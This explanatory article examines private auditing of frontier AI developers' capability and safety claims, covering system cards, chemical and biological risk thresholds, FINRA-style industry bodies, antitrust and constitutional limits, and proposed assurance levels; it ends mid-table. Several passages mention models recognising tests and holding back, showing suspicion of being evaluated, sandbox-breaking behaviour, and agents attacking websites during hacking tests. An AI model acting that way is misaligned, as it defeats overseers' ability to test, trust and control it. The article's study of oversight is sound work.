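# Private auditing of frontier AI developers' capability and safety claims

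## What is claimed, who checks it and who relies on the result

Private auditing of frontier AI developers means that bodies outside a company check what it publishes about its AI systems. The practice is new and mostly voluntary. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. With a new model, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what precautions the developer has taken. Customers, investors, insurers and governments act on these reports, though few of them could repeat the tests. The dispute over private auditing is about who should check the reports on their behalf, and on what terms.

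In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached the first of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted users in September, and a more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5.1, to everyone else.

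To believe this, an outsider would want to know what result would have counted as reaching CB-2, which version of the model Anthropic tested, how much computing time the testers allowed it, and whether Anthropic left any awkward results out of the card. Some of that is public. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside readers worked through the published evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. However, they noted that most of the case rested on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that human participants in an automated task on designing RNA sequences had two to ten times the model's resources, so its score may understate its ability. They found no sign that any third party had examined the CB-2 claim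 before release. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but they could only test Anthropic's reasoning against the evidence it had chosen to publish, and they could not have detected an omitted result.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about measured capability are the easiest to check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anyone with the model, the test set and the settings could rerun this test. The settings can change the score. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI lowered a biology score for its GPT-6 Astra model from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had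 web search on and the models in the comparison did not. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, had run that test. The error was small, but readers could not have found it from the score alone.

Claims that a dangerous capability is absent, such as the CB-2 judgement, are harder to verify. One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may mean that it cannot, that the testers did not try hard enough, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Anthropic reported that the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Such claims can also depend on earlier ones. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also concluded that its model fell short of CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. A mistake in the earlier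 judgement would therefore carry over to the later one. Other developers make the same kind of claim. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Developers also claim that their safeguards work. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's restrictions. The value of Anthropic's claim depends on who searched and for how long, and the claim can become outdated. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that system cards show how safeguards performed at launch, not what happened afterwards. SecureBio now regularly repeats its own test of biology refusals, and in early November one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from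 about 37% to 57%.

Finally, a developer may claim to have followed its own policy. Anthropic stated that it had tested Mythos 5.1 as required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Checking such a claim takes documents and interviews at least as much as access to the model, and a finding about what one model can do today may not settle whether the developer complied. For example, the policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that internal use of the model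 did not accelerate its research by a factor of two. A day after the release, however, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that even the narrower statement about Mythos 5.2 was too confident, since Anthropic's own estimate was 1.88 with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

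### Words for checking

Standards bodies classify a check by the checker's relation to what is being checked. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own work, as Anthropic acknowledged it did for most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest as a buyer or user. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics across Mozilla's scanning campaigns. This is useful evidence, but it concerns Mozilla's purposes, and Mozilla had worked closely with Anthropic all year. A third party is independent of the developer and has no such interest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses frontier models, both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

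People use "audit" loosely for almost anything such a third party does. The CB-2 claim helps to pull the terms apart.

An evaluation, such as the RNA design task, is a test of a model's behaviour or ability. The task's score bears on CB-2 only if someone supplies an argument connecting skill at designing RNA sequences with skill at making new weapons.

An audit starts from the claim and looks for evidence that would support or undermine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor of the CB-2 claim would read the transcripts, look at how the experts graded them, ask which results Anthropic left out and perhaps run further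 evaluations. The auditor would then state a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for stating that confidence. They also require deep access to non-public information, so the LessWrong review, though careful, would not meet their definition.

Inspection is narrower. An inspector checks whether a particular thing meets a requirement at a particular time. At Anthropic, an inspector could confirm that the released model was the one tested, or that the biology filters on Fable 5.1 were running, but neither finding would show that the tests were good.

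Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets a set standard, so that others can rely on the certificate without reading the audit behind it. A certificate for Mythos 5.1 might say only that the model was below CB-2 on a given date, under a given definition. But Anthropic wrote that definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of its own models, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Even if the change was an improvement, a certifier would be vouching for a model's position relative to a threshold that the company can change. People also dispute whether such thresholds are precise enough to test.

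Accreditation is an assessment of the auditor. An accreditor would check whether SecureBio, for example, has the biologists, procedures and independence to audit a CB-2 claim, but would not judge Mythos 5.1 itself. An accredited auditor could still be wrong about Mythos 5.1.

### The chain of parties

A full system of checking has a developer that makes the claim, an auditor that checks it, an accreditor that vouches for the auditor, a public regulator that stands behind the accreditor, and a relying party who acts on the result. Arrangements vary a good deal, but in industries with mature auditing, and in many proposals for AI, the links look roughly like this:

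| Link | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and auditor | Usually the developer; sometimes donors | Usually the developer | The auditor can publish a bad finding or resign; the developer can cut off access or future work |
| Auditor and accreditor | Auditors through fees, or developers through a levy | The accreditor admits auditors to its list | The accreditor can suspend an auditor or strike it off |
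| Accreditor and public regulator | The industry, the taxpayer or both | The regulator or a statute recognises the accreditor | The regulator can reject the accreditor's rules or withdraw recognition |
| Developer and relying party | Customers and investors fund the developer, and seldom pay the auditor | The relying party rarely has a say in who audits | Customers can leave, investors can sell, injured people can sue |

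Most of the practical experience with auditing frontier AI so far concerns the relationship between developer and auditor, in which the developer has more power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for examining Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products still give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, already has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic. The contract also determines what the public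 may read. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

Oversight of AI auditors exists mainly as proposals. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. If nobody can revoke accreditation, an auditor that approves everything risks only its reputation, and the people judging that reputation cannot see its work.

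### Why the developer knows more, and who gains from a check

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research takes place inside the frontier companies. Developers also have models that nobody else has used, and they know how hard their staff tried to make a test succeed. Some of this secrecy is justified, so publishing everything is not a complete remedy. Brundage and colleagues point out that a detailed account of how someone might misuse a model could help people misuse it.

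Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much an assessment can depend on unpublished material. The report had public and private versions, and both addressed whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR read the private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly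 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Readers could not have reached that conclusion from the public version alone.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. A developer that decides whether it has crossed such a threshold therefore also decides when its own obligations take effect.

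Still, the developer does not know everything. Anthropic warned investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and might do so again. An auditor who only reads the company's files will miss what the company missed. Although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

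The public has an interest in outside checks because a hospital or an insurer, for example, cannot sensibly test a model for weapons-related capabilities itself. Testing can also make the product safer, even if no one outside the developer reads the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which found problems that developers fixed before release.

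The honest developer's interest is less obvious. Suppose that two companies both announce that their models fall short of CB-2, and that one has paid for months of expert testing while the other has run a cheap quiz. Readers see the same sentence twice and discount it equally. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection: the careful company bears the cost, and the careless one makes a similar claim for less. A credible check breaks the tie, and some invented numbers show by how much. Let readers believe at the start that half of all such claims are true, and let an auditor approve 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The share of approved claims that are true is then

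(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

so approval lifts a reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. If a laxer auditor approves 60% of the false claims, approval lifts it only to 60%. If the auditor approves false claims as readily as true ones, approval adds nothing. An honest developer therefore does best with a strict auditor, provided that readers can tell strict auditors from lax ones. A developer with something to hide would rather they could not.

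Brundage and colleagues also name more practical gains, including earlier discovery of faults, evidence for use in court and easier insurance. They concede that audits cost money, and that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may end up at a disadvantage. Careless companies may therefore be the last to accept voluntary audits.

Some people want developers' claims checked by an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, much as FINRA does for American securities brokers under a public regulator. Others prefer independent auditors who work inside the developers and can see their staff, records and unreleased models. A third group wants the state to license private firms to do the checking. Defenders of public regulation reply that none of these can be trusted without a regulator that can demand evidence, overrule verdicts and impose penalties. Others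 say developers must publish their evidence before anyone certifies their claims, because if the evidence stays hidden, the public just has one more organisation to trust.

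## The case for an industry body modelled on securities self-regulation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it through fees, and it writes rules for them, inspects their offices and can bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, officials at the US Treasury and a group of three frontier developers all used FINRA as a template for a body to check AI models.

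### How the SEC delegates to FINRA

American stock exchanges governed their own members long before there was a federal regulator. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let the exchanges keep governing their members, provided that they registered with the SEC and enforced federal law as well as their own rules. But many brokers did business outside the exchanges, where no such body oversaw them. The Maloney Act of 1938 therefore added section 15A to the Exchange Act, which let brokers form a registered association with power over its members. They formed one the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to become FINRA.

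Section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a broker that deals with the general public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Most of FINRA's power comes from this requirement. FINRA cannot issue a subpoena, but under Rule 8210 it can demand a member's records and question the member's staff, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

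If FINRA wants to restrict how brokers sell a risky new product, its staff draft a rule and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Under section 19 of the Act, the SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve the rule or start proceedings that may lead to its rejection. The process can take 240 days if every extension is used. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St Louis, stressed in an AFP report carried by the Moroccan outlet Le360 that FINRA can devise its own rules but the SEC has to approve them.

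Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow it. A FINRA panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which may cancel or reduce the penalty, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. If FINRA neglects its duties, the SEC can censure it, remove its directors or revoke its registration.

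Exchanges have a separate power over the companies whose shares they list. To list on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, a company must accept the exchange's listing standards, which cover matters such as the independence of directors and the prompt release of important news. The exchange can delist a company that breaks them. The SEC also reviews these standards, and Congress has sometimes used them to impose its own requirements. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it told the SEC to make every exchange refuse to list companies that lacked an independent audit committee.

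### What FINRA does not check

The comparison with AI is flawed because FINRA supervises brokers and does not check what ordinary companies claim about themselves. If a listed carmaker exaggerates its profits, its auditors should notice (a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees them), the exchange can delist it, and the SEC can sue it. FINRA would get involved only if a broker misled customers while selling the shares. A frontier developer is more like the carmaker than the broker, since it makes a product and publishes claims about it.

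FINRA's regulation of brokers' advertising is close to auditing AI developers' claims. Its Rule 2210 requires advertising to be fair and balanced, and firms must send FINRA some kinds of advertisement for review. A similar rule for AI developers could require system cards to report unfavourable test results as prominently as favourable ones. That would address selective disclosure, where a developer publishes nothing false but omits what looks bad. However, people who want a "FINRA for AI" have mostly wanted it to do other things.

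### The plans of 2026

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. The body would classify models as "frontier" by their scores on a set of benchmarks. It would then work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

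At first, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to write tests that developers had never seen, so that they couldn't train models to pass them, and to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

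Thirty days would be much better than the four working days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra. It comes to about 21 working days, just over the twenty that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. But Hassabis's wording makes thirty days the maximum, so a developer could offer less. He also doesn't define what counts as passing. A body can measure a model's skill at biology fairly objectively, but someone still has to decide what level is too high.

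In August, Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work and became chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) names him as the most notable technology figure behind a set of principles that King Charles III launched on 4 December. Those principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. The federal body that Hassabis described in July did not exist when he endorsed them.

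The Treasury's version became public three days after his. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help AI companies set the safety standards. The plan was with the White House chief of staff, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Bloomberg's sources left several matters unclear, including what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

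The White House drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes this to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved. By late November, according to Tam's *United States*, the federal approach still relied largely on voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and bills in Congress to require independent audits had not become law.

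The three companies meanwhile went ahead without the government. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch their own body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* says SAFA is meant to support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The planners disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself. As of early December, it had no confirmed launch.

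The field is so small that almost anyone who understands frontier models well enough to advise on their testing will have some tie to the companies or their evaluators. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser, runs METR, which would presumably need to meet whatever qualifications SAFA set for auditors. Paul Christiano, another candidate, advises the federal government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The list of names under discussion may change a good deal, since some people on it had not yet heard from the companies.

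Set beside the securities industry, the two plans with known tasks look like this:

| Job | Who does it for securities | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules for members | FINRA, with SEC approval | Yes, at first as recommended practices | Yes, on incidents and voluntary commitments |
| Check a company's claims | Accounting firms | Partly, by testing models itself | Mainly through outside testers; its own testing undecided |
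| Set standards for the checkers | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Would encourage outside auditors | Yes |
| Keep offenders out of the market | FINRA for brokers, exchanges for listed companies | Eventually, through required tests | No known power |
| Punish false statements | SEC and the courts | Not mentioned | No known power |

Hassabis's body would be part broker regulator and part testing laboratory. Its test results could contradict a developer's claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. SAFA would be more useful for checking claims such as "we followed our own policy", because an auditor can check compliance much more easily once someone has defined what the policy requires. Neither plan includes checking a whole system card for omissions.

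### Why an industry body might do this well

The case for delegation starts from the government's weaknesses, which Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law describes in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The government has fewer AI experts than the developers do. It either follows slow procedures or improvises and treats companies arbitrarily. Its institutions are also not well suited to making the large investments that the science of testing needs.

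Events last summer support the complaint about improvisation. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before release. Both companies called the government's demands excessive, which was obviously in their interest, but a body with published tests would at least have told them the requirements beforehand. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour pre-release testing by an outside body that can limit access to models it finds too dangerous.

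The strongest part of the argument is probably that a body funded by the industry can offer salaries closer to those of the developers and buy the computing power that large tests need. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders think that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. The companies have an interest in saying so, since they want a body of their own. But Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, former officials and policy specialists with no such stake, agree about the shortage of people. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they write that the ability to test frontier models in a scientifically valid way has increasingly moved into private companies.

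They also see the danger in industry money. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but no company money should influence the definition of "safe" or "tested", so the specifications would need neutral funding. This seems a better rule than limiting the industry's share of the budget, because a developer gains far more from a lenient definition than from a cheap server. The plan for SAFA does the opposite, because the companies that expect to face the tests are designing the body that will set the standards.

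Speed is a weaker argument for an industry body than it first appears. Hassabis wants to revise the tests perhaps every three months. If each change needed approval on the SEC's timetable, one contested revision could take 240 days, by which time two more would be due. The SEC lets some routine FINRA rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them. An AI regulator could do the same for new test questions while keeping control of the pass mark, but the fastest changes would then be the ones it reviewed least closely.

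Membership may matter more than any of this. Evaluators currently get access to a developer's systems at the developer's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. FINRA does not have to negotiate access, because brokers agree to inspection when they join and cannot lawfully deal with the public if they leave. If AI developers faced the same choice, an evaluator could require them to hand over results omitted from a system card.

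Without a statute requiring membership, a developer can decline to join SAFA or leave after an unwelcome finding. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and says that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

Some supporters value independence from the president as much as independence from the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls. A body reporting to the SEC would be only partly protected from presidential control, because the president appoints the SEC's commissioners. Frazier suggests that other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than a US government agency. The Council on Foreign Relations piece questions whether this trust would extend to a body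 funded by American industry, and predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let such a body set international standards.

An industry body for auditing frontier AI would also face a security problem that FINRA has never had. Its reports on what unreleased models can do might be valuable to a hostile state, and its early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for spies. It would need security like an intelligence agency's, which would probably slow its hiring and limit what it could publish.

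### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the three behind SAFA. He accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* (Taha) quotes him accepting that AI needs guardrails but objecting that a few companies might decide who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". He was also alarmed that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the government to loosen antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez thinks the solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has also used the word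 "cartel" and wants each company to act on its own.

Gomez has a commercial interest, but the worry is reasonable. Three companies could write rules that suit their own methods or budgets and then tell customers that developers who don't meet them are unsafe. 李 reports that SAFA was not expected to include Meta or many open-model developers in its first assessments, though its standards could apply to them later. 李 also reports that some people in the industry feared SAFA would become a barrier to entry. A rival that caught up in 2028 might have to meet rules it had no part in writing.

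In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel conduit who had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. A sincere belief in safety is not always a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled against the association and declined to weigh competition against safety. Courts would apply much the same reasoning to an agreement among AI developers to slow down because competition makes them reckless.

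AFP's report in Le360 states that even a body set up purely on the industry's initiative would need a law, partly to protect it from accusations of collusion. That is probably too sweeping, because companies can usually agree on how to test something if others may take part and everyone remains free to ignore the result. A 2004 statute also limits the antitrust damages that open and balanced standards organisations face, although it does not protect the companies that take part in them. The legal risk rises sharply once members agree to delay releases, slow their research or refuse business to a company that fails the test. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would carry this higher risk.

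Public supervision can remove much of the antitrust risk. The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) after it cut off two Texas dealers from its members' telephone lines without a hearing, a decision the SEC had no power to review. Fixed commission rates look more anticompetitive, but the exchange won *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) because the SEC had power over those rates.

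The Exchange Act bars FINRA's rules from burdening competition unnecessarily and requires that its members be fairly represented in its affairs. FINRA's public governors must also outnumber those from the industry. Hassabis proposes similar protections: his board would include open-source representatives, and models below the frontier would be exempt. Gomez's charge therefore has more force against SAFA, which would have no supervisor and, according to Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026), has neither a legal charter nor a defined means of enforcement. However, a body that cannot enforce anything will find it harder to shut out a rival.

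### Whether Congress may delegate this much

A statute could settle the antitrust problem, but it would raise a constitutional one. Congress may not hand governmental power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control over how that body uses it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let larger coal producers set working hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided on them. Appeals courts have upheld the Maloney Act on similar grounds, because the SEC can overrule the brokers' association.

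Frazier calls the argument for delegating AI oversight to private experts serious but incomplete. He writes that self-regulation has a history of failures and that its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers. Recent litigation over FINRA shows how one of those barriers might affect an industry body for AI.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA had tried to do so through an expedited procedure, and Alpine sued. A firm that loses its membership may be out of business before its appeal is heard, so the private body would in effect have made the final decision. The court did not decide Alpine's broader challenges to FINRA's structure, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025, so FINRA kept most of its powers.

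Horse racing provides a more recent test of the model. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce national racing rules under the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court in New Orleans found the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress soon gave the Commission that power. The same court then accepted the rule-making but objected to the authority's control of enforcement, while other appeals courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration. Anyone drafting a law for AI would be wise to give the public agency power to rewrite the body's rules and control its enforcement.

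An AI body would face the Alpine problem whenever it told a developer not to release a model. Suppose a model failed the body's biology test and the developer appealed. If the decision took effect at once, a private body would be keeping a product off the market before any public official had considered the case, and in this industry a company can lose its lead in a few months. If the decision had to wait for the appeal, the developer could release the failed model in the meantime. The agency could avoid both outcomes by reviewing the finding within days, but that would require experts in AI and biology, and the government's shortage of such experts was the main reason for delegating the work.

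This is a strong objection to letting the body decide alone, but not to letting it run tests. Congress could have the private body run the tests and a public agency decide whether to issue the order. The agency would need only a small expert staff, because checking the tests takes fewer people than running them. SAFA as planned would avoid the constitutional question, because a voluntary association uses no governmental power.

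### What a stock exchange could require

Exchange listing standards are another possible model, and they suit the checking of claims better than FINRA does because they apply to publicly traded companies and already cover what those companies disclose. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are listed. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering going public when Bloomberg reported on the Treasury plan in July.

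An exchange could, for example, require any listed frontier developer to have a third party audit its risk reports every year and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. It could also require the developer to announce promptly when an evaluator resigns or loses access to a model, much as listed companies must already announce a change of accountant. Neither rule would require the exchange to judge a model. A company that broke either rule would get a warning and time to comply, and would face delisting if it did not.

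The SEC would have to approve such a rule, and the courts have limited what it may approve. In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq standard that required companies to publish figures on board diversity and, if they lacked diverse directors, explain why. A federal appeals court threw out the standard in December 2024 because the SEC had not shown that the standard served the purposes of the Exchange Act. A listing rule that aimed to prevent engineered pandemics might fail for the same reason. A rule that aimed to stop investors from being misled about a developer's products would be easier to defend, since claims about what a model can do plainly affect the developer's share price.

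Exchanges also compete for listings, and one that imposed audits alone might lose the next large AI company to a rival. When Congress set requirements for audit committees, it avoided this problem by having the SEC bind all the exchanges at once. Delisting is a clumsy punishment because it hurts the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect. A listing rule also would not cover developers that stay private. The exchange could not assess the auditor's report it relied on, so investors would gain little unless the auditor had seen what went on inside the developer.

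## The case for independent auditors inside the developers

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI until he left in October 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes his complaint that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The developer would give them access to unpublished information under strict security.

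They want private organisations to do most of this work, under minimum standards set by governments, partly because governments struggle to hire AI experts. They also worry that making governments the main auditors would concentrate power, since governments will already regulate AI and use it for national security.

The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits.

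### Why audit the whole company

An auditor could spend a month testing the chatbot a developer sells and correctly find it safe, but that finding may still give a false picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

A developer usually has many systems, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and an auditor may examine only the best-behaved one. An audit of the right system can also become outdated. If the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter a week later, the risk changes even if the model stays the same.

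A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack, yet complete each step if asked in separate conversations. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use. A developer may protect its public service well but leave its own servers poorly secured. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and suspect there are more cases.

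Some risks arise during development, so a test of the released product would miss them. This year, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), AI agents attacked business and government websites while their developers were testing how well they could hack. An auditor of the whole company could have asked beforehand how it isolated its tests, who was watching them and who had the authority to stop them.

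Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to examine a company's AI systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned. Governance covers who decides on a release, what happens after an incident and whether staff feel able to object. For example, a company might have a complete set of signed release checklists, but interviews might show that managers signed them after the launch date was fixed.

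The drawback of this breadth is that judging whether a company has a healthy safety culture takes much more discretion than rerunning a test of a model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria detailed enough for such audits. Until someone does, two competent auditors could disagree about the same company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit might involve three weeks of testing or several years inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to state which of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit reached. The level indicates how much confidence the audit's conclusions warrant, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

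Their estimates from January 2026, which they describe as very uncertain, were as follows:

| Level | Duration | Auditors | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | An accredited organisation, with specialists where needed | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
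| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
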